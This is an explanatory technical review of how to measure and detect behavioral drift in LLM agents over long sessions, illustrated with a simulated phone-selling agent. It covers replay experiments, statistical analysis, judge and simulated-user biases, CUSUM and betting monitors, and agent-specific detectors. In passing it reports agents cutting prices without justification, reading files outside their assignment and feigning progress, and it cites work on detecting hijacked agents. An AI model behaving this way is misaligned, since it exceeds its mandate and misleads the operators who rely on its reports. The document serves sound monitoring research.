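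$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{D_{t_{i-1}} + D_{t_i}}{2}\,(t_i - t_{i-1})$$

The area under the distance curve measures the total distance over a run, but it doesn't show whether the distance grew. Over 20 turns, a constant distance of 0.1 gives an area of 2, and so does a distance that rises steadily from 0 to 0.2. The researcher also needs the curve to tell these runs apart.

Embedding distance also works only if two wordings of the same answer get nearly the same embedding. It can also miss a real change, because "I never sell below 60 dollars" and "I sometimes sell below 60 dollars" share most of their words. Asking each probe several times at the start shows how much the distance varies without any drift. The answers are still self-reports, which stayed stable in the ADHD persona experiments while the behavior faded. An offer from a test buyer is therefore a better probe than a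 question about the seller's values.

A language model judge can score qualities that have no formula, such as courtesy, but it needs a suitable scoring form. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of conversations, the automatic checks caught 2 of the 9 recurring faults that human reviewers confirmed. They mostly missed faults that show only across several turns, such as losing track of the cart.

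However, the judge model had often recorded these faults. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and it scored 113 of them under "brand voice". The form's only other categories were intent and personalization, and the check that could fail a conversation used none of the three scores. The low catch rate therefore reflects the form and the surrounding program more than the model's ability to detect faults.

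The judge also needs the right background material. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving a judge the source behind an answer raised the share of errors it found by 32 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. For the phone seller, the judge should see the instruction, the current stock and any promises to the buyer, but not the rest of the record.

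### Replaying the same late round

If the price falls, the next step is to find out why. The researcher takes each finished run and presents the same buyer at round 40 after four versions of the history:

- **Real:** the agent's own record.
- **Corrected:** the same record at the same length, with the agent's unjustified price cuts replaced by good sales.
- **Irrelevant:** unrelated text of the same length, divided into the same number of turns.
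- **None:** only the original instruction, the current stock and the buyer's offer.

The first three versions keep the instruction as it stood at round 40, so if compaction had already removed it, they lack it too. The table shows the result to expect if each cause acts alone. "Normal" is the price a fresh agent gets from an ordinary buyer.

| Cause of the low price | Real | Corrected | Irrelevant | None | Further check |
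|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weakness or a harder buyer | Low | Low | Low | Low | Try other buyers: only a constant weakness persists |
| Context length | Low | Low | Low | Normal | Halve the irrelevant text: price rises |
| Instruction lost in compaction | Low | Low | Low | Normal | Restore the instruction: price returns to normal |
| Self-conditioning | Low | Normal | Normal | Normal | Credit the old sales to another seller: price stays low |
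| Loyalty to earlier answers | Low | Normal | Normal | Normal | Credit the old sales to another seller: price rises |
| Instruction outweighed by buyers' pleas | Low | Low | Normal | Normal | Repeat the instruction: price rises |
| Sensible adaptation to poorer buyers | Low | Low | Normal | Normal | Repeat the instruction: price stays low |

In real tests, several causes will usually contribute to the drift. Suppose the average price is 70 dollars with the real history, 76 with the corrected history, 78 with irrelevant text and 80 with no history. If the effects add up, the agent's mistakes account for 6 dollars of the 10-dollar loss, length for 2 and the rest of the conversation for 2.

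Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for users who revise their requests in *When Users Change Their Minds*. The average score was 0.778 when the final request came in a single message and 0.469 when users reached it through revisions. In a control conversation with as many turns but no revisions, it was 0.734. The extra turns alone account for only about a seventh of the loss. But the control conversation gave the complete request at the start, so the rest of the loss reflects both the revisions and receiving the information bit by bit.

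A corrected history removes mistakes and also gives the model good examples to copy. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) gave models histories with no errors in the assistant's replies, and the models' scores stayed largely stable as the number of turns rose. The paper suggests that the models imitated the earlier replies. To separate the two effects, the researcher can add a version of the history with neutral replies, such as the "Acknowledged" that Li and colleagues used.

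*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) gives an example of such a comparison. It had models continue their own conversations, conversations written by GPT-5.5, or the GPT-5.5 conversations with the content removed from the assistant's replies. On one type of task, the models benefited nearly as much from the stripped conversations as from the full GPT-5.5 ones, so most of the benefit came from removing their own earlier replies rather than from showing them better ones.

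Li and colleagues matched the length of the irrelevant text by counting words, but models process tokens, so the researcher should match the number of tokens. Real text on another subject can also change behavior in ways that filler doesn't, as *ContextEcho* found with coding sessions, so it's worth trying both kinds of text.

The real history should come from the agent under test. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues had one model write the early turns and another write the last. On a test of following instructions, the success rate ranged from 8 percentage points lower to 13 points higher than when one model wrote every turn. Using another model's history therefore mixes the effect of a long conversation with the effect of switching models.

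These replays are affordable. Thirty runs of forty rounds require 1,200 replies. For each reply, the agent reads about half the final history on average, so it reads the equivalent of 600 full histories in total. Sampling five replies for each version at round 40 adds 600 replies, 450 of which require a full-length history, so the replays increase the amount of text the agent reads by about three quarters. If money is short, the researcher should sample fewer replies per history before reducing the number of runs.

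### Analyzing whole runs

Thirty runs of forty rounds produce 1,200 prices, but these are not 1,200 independent observations, because an early event can affect the rest of a run. If $n$ runs have $T$ rounds each and prices within a run have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information about the average price as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nT}{1 + (T-1)\rho}$$

independent prices. With $\rho = 0.3$, that is only 94. Treating every round as independent would make chance differences look far more certain than they are.

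The simplest remedy is to fit a line to each run:

$$y_{it} = a_i + b_i t + e_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the price in run $i$ at round $t$, $b_i$ is the change per round and $e_{it}$ is the remaining variation. The researcher averages the 30 slopes and uses a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of that average. This involves drawing 30 whole runs at random, with repeats allowed, averaging their slopes, and repeating the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these averages form a 95% confidence interval.

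The weighting of runs can change the result. When Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time, the average improvement was 0.148 with every conversation weighted equally and 0.110 with every replacement weighted equally, which gave longer conversations more weight because they contributed more replacements. The researcher should also plot the individual runs, because an average slope of zero can result from some runs rising while others fall, and a straight line is a poor fit for a sudden drop after compaction.

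*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) instead averages the scores of all conversations present at each turn and fits one line to those averages. If some conversations end early, the later averages describe a different group from the earlier ones. This can create the appearance of drift or hide real drift, as two invented cases show:

| Run | Case 1, rounds 1–20 | Case 1, rounds 21–40 | Case 2, rounds 1–20 | Case 2, rounds 21–40 |
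|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | Ended | 85 | 80 |
| B | 85 | Ended | 85 | 80 |
| C | 75 | 75 | 75 | Ended |
| D | 75 | 75 | 75 | Ended |
| Average | 80 | 75 | 80 | 80 |

In the first case, the average falls by 5 dollars even though no seller changes its price. In the second, the average stays the same even though both remaining sellers lower their prices by 5 dollars.

The same problem can affect published curves. In the Assistant Axis experiments, Lu and colleagues averaged each turn over the conversations that reached it and left out turns reached by fewer than ten conversations. This minimum prevents very noisy averages, but the later averages may still come from an unusual group of conversations.

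Separate slopes solve the problem in both invented cases, but they don't help if drift itself ends the runs. A seller that starts cutting prices may sell out by round 25, so its worst rounds never happen. The best protection is to make every run the same length, for example by refilling the stock. Otherwise, the researcher should report how many runs remain at each round and why the others ended.

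Missing answers also need a scoring rule. Zhang, Cao and colleagues gave a zero whenever the model produced no answer they could score, while Li and colleagues treated incomplete requests as missing data. Suppose that 10 of 100 late rounds have no usable answer and 81 of the other 90 are correct. Accuracy is 81% if the missing answers count as wrong and 90% if they are excluded. A garbled reply from the agent should count as a failure, but a lost internet connection should not.

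### Checking the simulated user and the judge

Researchers often use a language model to play the user, because hiring people for long conversations is expensive. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 such simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. When GPT-4o played the user, 1.0% of its messages were short and 49.0% were polite. For people, the figures were 29.0% and 15.3%. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The people were playing assigned customers, so real customers may behave differently from both groups.

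*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) found that models continuing real meetings and debates produced far fewer misunderstandings, interruptions and similar behaviors than people did. When prompted to produce these behaviors at a human rate, the models produced too many.

A consistently easygoing user won't create a trend in the agent's behavior, but may hide drift that occurs only under pressure. A user whose behavior changes can create a trend even if the agent hasn't drifted. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes how models that play people can gradually depart from their assigned roles. If a simulated buyer became less insistent in this way, prices would rise without any change in the seller. Starting each buyer with an empty history avoids this. In longer conversations, the researcher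 can score the user's messages turn by turn, or send the late messages to a fresh agent.

The program that connects the two models may also cause some apparent persona drift by labeling speakers in a confusing way. When Luo and Laban had two copies of GPT-4o-mini talk to each other using an ordinary shared history, human annotators found that one copy took on the other's role in 82% of sampled conversations. They found no such cases when the program labeled every line as "self" or "partner" from the point of view of the model reading it.

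A judge that reads the whole record has a similar problem, because it reads much more text for round 40 than for round 2. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists biases to test for, including a preference for longer agent records even when the extra steps add nothing. The order of the material can also matter. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset when the two texts were swapped.

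Hints about the expected result can also bias the judge. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that confirmed an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, but still failed the agent after reading a false assessment attributed to an expert. The researcher should hide the round number and the version of the history from the judge, shuffle the replies, and provide a similar amount of background for each. Placing a few identical replies at early and late points will show whether the judge's standards change.

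People should check samples of a judge's labels from early and late rounds separately, because high overall agreement can hide errors that change over the interaction. Kamoi and colleagues' judge marked 42 turns as unclear in intent, while human annotators marked 9.8 on average, yet its counts for individual conversations had a correlation of 0.67 with theirs. A constant overcount would not change the slope across rounds, but one that grows with the length of the record would look like drift. Zhou and colleagues also recommend repeating a smaller set of tasks with human users to see whether the main conclusions hold.

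### Composite drift scores

Some researchers combine many measures into a single drift score. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index for systems of several agents:

$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,C + 0.25\,T + 0.25\,I + 0.20\,B$$

The four parts of the index cover the consistency of responses ($C$), tool use ($T$), coordination between agents ($I$) and behavioral boundaries ($B$). Behavioral boundaries include new kinds of error and how often people have to step in. Each part is the average of three measures scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

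Rath simulated 847 workflows rather than running real agents. The reported fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% and the small p-values reflect the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how often real agents drift. The paper's list of limitations nevertheless describes the data as coming from financial-services applications.

Rath does not derive the weights or the threshold. If all three boundary measures fell to zero while everything else stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.80, which is too high to signal drift. A system could therefore make new errors and need human help constantly without being flagged. A sensible change of tools, however, would lower the index.

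The Intent Drift Score, from *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, combines signals about meaning, structure and timing. Its reported correlation with human ratings is above 0.82 on dialogue and planning benchmarks, which are better evidence than a simulation with built-in drift. But the published abstract omits how the signals are weighted and which agents produced the conversations. The score is designed to move in only one direction as a conversation gets longer. If it can only rise, the score of a seller that lapses in round 10 will stay higher even if the seller recovers by round 15.

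## How to detect drift while an agent is running

A shop that wants to stop a sales agent when it drifts has to decide after each round, from one unfinished session, whether the agent's behavior has changed, whereas a researcher can wait until every run has finished to test for drift. Statisticians call the shop's problem change detection.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), a position paper without experiments, describes a drift monitor with two parts. The first scores each turn, for example by whether the agent made an error. The second, an alarm rule, combines the scores so far into one number and raises an alarm when that number passes a threshold.

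Two quantities describe how well the rule works. The average run length is the mean number of turns before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the mean number of turns between a real change and the alarm. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay.

### CUSUM step by step

The classic alarm rule is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running sum $S_t$ of evidence for a change, starting from zero:

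$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad x_t = \ln\frac{p_1(z_t)}{p_0(z_t)}$$

Here $z_t$ is the score at turn $t$, $p_0$ gives the probability of that score under normal behavior, and $p_1$ gives its probability after the change.

Suppose the phone seller normally makes an error in 5% of turns, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 15%. An error is three times as likely after the change, so it adds $\ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10$ to the sum. A correct turn is slightly less likely after the change, so it adds $\ln(0.85/0.95) = -0.11$. About ten correct turns cancel one error.

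| Turn | Result | Change | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | −0.11 | 0 (floor) |
| 2 | Error | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | Correct | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| 4 | Correct | −0.11 | 0.88 |
| 5 | Error | +1.10 | 1.98 |
| 6 | Error | +1.10 | 3.08 |

Without the floor at zero, a long run of correct turns would push the sum far below zero, and a later rise in errors would take much longer to detect.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows that a threshold of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ guarantees an average of at least $1/\alpha$ turns before a false alarm. For an average of at least 1,000 turns, the threshold is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. At an error rate of 15%, the sum grows by an average of $0.15 \times 1.10 - 0.85 \times 0.11 \approx 0.07$ per turn, so it takes about 98 turns to reach the threshold.

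The guarantee is conservative. If the turns are independent, a threshold of 6.9 gives an average run length of close to 30,000 turns and a delay of about 90. Lowering the threshold to about 3.6 would give an average run length of about 1,000 turns, but the delay would still be about 44 turns, which is longer than the seller's forty-round session.

The detection delay is long because a single yes-or-no answer per turn contains little information. A different alarm rule would not shorten it much, because CUSUM already has the shortest worst-case delay of any rule with the same average run length when both error rates are known.

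The shop also has to guess how large the change will be. If errors rose only to 8%, this running sum would still fall slightly on an average turn, so an alarm would be unlikely for a long time. One remedy, described in the review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), is to average several detectors tuned to changes of different sizes.

### Richer scores and pooled sessions

A more informative score shortens the delay. Suppose the seller's prices normally follow a bell curve with a mean of 80 dollars and a standard deviation of 10, and the mean then drops to 70. The CUSUM increment for each sale is $(75 - \text{price})/10$, so a sale at 62 dollars adds 1.3. After the drop, the sum grows by an average of 0.5 per round and reaches the threshold of 6.9 in about 14 rounds. If the shop recorded only whether each price was below 75 dollars, the same drop would take about 22 rounds to detect.

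*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) found a similar advantage within single answers. It compared detectors that look for the point where a model starts to make things up. At the same false-alarm rate, a CUSUM with a learned score took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the onsets it caught, while a simpler score took 31.

Operators can also combine several signals. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to multiple measures of how surprising an agent's behavior is, using only healthy runs as the baseline. With an open-weight model, operators could add activation projections as another signal.

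The other way to get more information is to pool sessions. If twenty phone sellers work at the same time and all start making errors in 15% of turns, the shop collects 98 turns of evidence in about five rounds. But pooling works only for changes that the sessions share. If only one of the twenty sellers drifts, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 5.5%, which is easy to miss.

To detect drift that depends on session length, the shop can instead pool turns by round number and compare the error rate in all fortieth rounds with the rate in all first rounds. This won't identify the seller that is drifting today, but the shop can use it to decide when to start a fresh session.

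### Dependent turns and unclean baselines

The calculations so far assume that turns are independent. As Xie points out, that assumption is hard to justify in real use, and an agent's errors can cluster.

Suppose the seller still makes errors in 5% of turns over the long run, but half of its errors are followed by another. The chance that four particular turns in a row are all wrong is $0.05 \times 0.5^3$, or 1 in 160. If errors were independent, it would be 1 in 160,000. Four errors in a row add 4.4 to the sum, enough to set off an alarm at the lower threshold, so false alarms would be far more common than the shop expects.

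Shin and colleagues' guarantee requires the baseline to hold at every turn, whatever happened before, though it doesn't require independence. Here, the chance of an error right after another is 50%, not 5%, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The shop might still want to know about such a cluster, since self-conditioning would also produce one.

A detector also needs examples of behavior without drift, which can be hard to find. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tested detectors on dialogues with a scheduled change and used dialogues without one as the baseline. But performance collapsed in the baseline dialogues too. For one measure, most configurations had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. The other measures caught at most 11% of the drifts within 33 turns.

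The main monitor in that experiment also needed time to learn a baseline of normal behavior, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first scheduled change came at turn 34. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated agents that learn from one another and found that fixed baselines flagged legitimate learning, while continuously updated baselines could adjust to a slow change without raising an alarm.

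### Betting against the baseline

A newer family of tests treats monitoring as a gambling game. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a version in which the gambler puts one new dollar into the game at every turn and bets that behavior has changed. Before seeing the next output, the gambler chooses a feature to bet on. The return $r_t$ is the feature's value in that output minus its average in a sample of normal outputs. With $\lambda$ for the share of the money at stake, the gambler's total is

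$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the feature is whether the phone seller gives away an accessory, which it normally does in 10% of rounds. A round with a free accessory has a return of 0.9 and multiplies the money by 1.45. A round without one has a return of −0.1 and multiplies the money by 0.95. If the seller gave away an accessory every round, the total would pass 1,000 dollars in round 16.

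If nothing has changed, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so on average the gambler has no more money than they put in. Reaching 1,000 dollars therefore takes at least 1,000 turns on average, and an alarm set at that total has the same guarantee as the CUSUM threshold of 6.9.

A monitor that bets can change the feature it measures while it runs, as long as each bet is placed before the result is known. An ordinary monitor measures a feature chosen in advance, so it may miss drift that nobody expected. Zhou and colleagues let a language model suggest features as yes-or-no questions. In a stream of restaurant reviews where mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, the model found the right question, and this detector caught the change faster than any other except one that had been told what the change was. Adaptive detectors also beat fixed ones on draft clinical notes from before and after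 a software update.

In simulations, a normal sample of 30 examples was usually enough to keep false alarms at or below the intended rate. But the theory assumes that observations are independent and that the normal sample contains no drift. The experiments used sudden changes in separate reviews, photographs and notes, not the connected turns of an agent session. The betting method also watched at least 30 observations before placing the first bet, which would use up most of the phone seller's session.

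*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a related test that is better suited to single sessions. After each step, a second model scores the run so far. The test calculates how many times more likely the whole sequence of scores is in failed runs than in successful ones. If the alarm goes off when this ratio reaches 20, at most 5% of successful runs will trigger it, however long they last.

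This test uses the probability of the whole sequence, so the turns don't have to be independent. But developers have to estimate those probabilities from recorded runs. When they also set the threshold from a separate sample of successful runs, the 5% limit holds only with high probability, and the limit could become unreliable on a new kind of task.

### Three detectors built for agents

The alarm rule can only be as good as the score it uses. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) scores the user's prompts by comparing them with example sentences. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses a monitor called RGE to track whether an agent keeps to its role, goal and evidence. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, which turns a coding agent's actions into a graph.

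| Detector | Signal | Test data | Main result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | Similarity of the user's prompt to good and bad examples | 100 prompts written for the test | AUC of 0.92 | No rate published |
| RGE | Departures from role, goal and evidence | 248 constructed runs | F1 above 93% for drift with the two larger models | At most 4.2% of normal runs with those models |
| LivePlan | Loops, long phases and skipped phases | Two sets of real coding tasks | 5 to 15 percentage points more tasks solved | No rate published |

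AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. F1 combines the share of bad cases that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

#### Anchor texts

Compass is an add-on for coding agents such as Claude Code. It embeds each user prompt and finds the three most similar "anchors" in a list of good behaviors and the three most similar in a list of bad ones. The prompt's score is its average similarity to the good anchors minus its average similarity to the bad ones. If those averages are 0.42 and 0.47, the score is −0.05, which is below the alarm threshold of −0.032.

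The wording of the anchors made the largest difference. The AUC was 0.51 when the anchors were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness". Rewriting them as concrete first-person sentences, such as one about checking a live website after an update, raised it to 0.79. Switching to a different embedding model raised it to 0.84, and adding ten more bad anchors raised it to 0.92.

Wang based those last ten anchors on test prompts that the detector had misclassified, so 0.92 overstates how well it would do on new prompts. Wang reports 0.83 on prompts from real sessions in the abstract, but writes in the main text that the results of that test are still to come. In Wang's own sessions, about 80% of false alerts came from automatic system messages, which Compass now filters out.

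The more basic problem is that Compass scores the user's prompts rather than the agent's behavior. The same prompt gets the same score at turn 2 and turn 200, even if the agent handles it well the first time and badly the second. Compass can flag requests that tend to lead to a known mistake, but it can't show that the agent has drifted.

#### Role, goal and evidence

RGE uses a language model to assess the agent's actions. The model first lists what the task requires. After each of the agent's steps, it fills in a form recording, for example, whether the action fits the agent's role and serves the goal, and whether the evidence supports it. Fixed formulas convert the form into three deviations between 0 and 1 and combine them with those from earlier steps. Because the language model doesn't determine when to raise an alarm, people can trace each alarm back to the entries that caused it.

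He et al. built their test from 80 desktop, finance and medical tasks. They paired normal runs with versions that started the same way but then departed from the task, for instance by reading files outside the agent's assignment. In a check with one model, they kept the runs but changed the task description. The deviation scores rose as they should, which suggests that RGE responds to whether the actions match the task.

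The runs averaged only 7.9 steps, and the researchers constructed the departures, so the results don't show how well RGE would detect drift that builds up over hundreds of turns. The test also included only 80 normal runs across the three fields, so one or two more false alarms would noticeably change the published rate.

RGE did much worse when an agent only appeared to be making progress, for example by rechecking evidence without completing a requirement or by continuing after the task was done. F1 for these runs ranged from 0% to 98.4%, with a median of 18.2%. The best results came from desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows when the work is complete. In finance and medicine tasks, pointless rechecking looked much like careful work.

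#### A graph of a coding agent's actions

In LivePlan's graph, each distinct action is a point, and arrows show the order in which the agent took them. An arrow back to an earlier point means the agent has repeated an action. These arrows reveal the kind of loop that tool-call entropy misses. LivePlan also labels the phase of each step, such as finding the bug or testing the repair, and flags an agent that skips a phase or spends too long in one. An advisor, usually a stronger language model, then suggests the next step.

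Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 28.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a difficult set of software problems, with LivePlan and 13.2% without it. Much of that gain came from the advice itself, since Gemini solved 26.1% when the advisor gave advice every five steps with no detector. Using the detector to time the advice added 2 to 5 percentage points for each of the three models tested.

LivePlan called on the advisor in 83% to 94% of the SWE-bench Pro runs. MiniMax-M2.5 solved 52.5% of the tasks without help, yet 83% of its runs triggered the advisor. More than a third of its runs must therefore have triggered the advisor on a task the model had solved alone, even if every run that didn't trigger it was also on such a task. These unneeded triggers did little harm. With the advisor, the three models failed 11 tasks that they had solved alone, but solved 92 that they had failed.

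Liu and colleagues define behavioral drift as a departure from common expectations, which includes inefficient habits an agent has from the start. By that definition, 86% of ordinary SWE-bench Pro runs contained drift. LivePlan is therefore better evidence that timely advice helps coding agents than that their behavior changes over a run.

### How many alarms are real?

False alarms matter more when an alarm stops a sale or calls in a person. The share of alarms that are false depends partly on how rare drift is. Suppose the shop runs 10,000 sessions and 1% of them drift. A detector that catches 90% of drifting sessions and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones will raise 90 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms will be real.

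In general, if a share $\pi$ of sessions drift, the detector catches a share $R$ of them, and it flags a share $F$ of normal sessions, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The table shows this share for a detector that catches 90% of drifting sessions.

| Sessions that drift | 5% of normal sessions flagged | 1% flagged | 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
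| 5% | 49% | 83% | 98% |
| 20% | 82% | 96% | Over 99% |

When drift is rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real far more than catching the last few drifting sessions does. If the detector caught every drifting session but still flagged 5% of normal ones, that share would rise only from 15% to 17%. Even RGE's false-alarm rate of up to 4.2% could produce about 416 false alarms in 9,900 normal sessions.

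A detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when drift is rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studied detectors of attacks on agents, which are also rare. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but when 2% of runs were attacks, it raised about 12 false alarms for every real one. Its alarms were real 11.7% of the time when all the other runs were ordinary, and 3.9% of the time when they were all harmless but hard to tell from attacks.

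Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that failing runs tend to be longer, so a detector could score well just by flagging long runs. To check a drift detector for this, the shop should measure its false alarms on normal sessions as long as the drifting ones.

A second check can filter out many false alarms. After each alarm, the shop could give the next buyer's offer to a fresh copy of the agent, along with the instruction and current stock, and compare the two replies. Suppose this check confirms 90% of real alarms and 5% of false ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Of the 585 alarms, it would confirm 81 real ones and about 25 false ones, so the share of real alarms would rise from 15% to 77%. The shop would have to run 585 extra checks and would miss 19 of the 100 drifting sessions instead of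 10.
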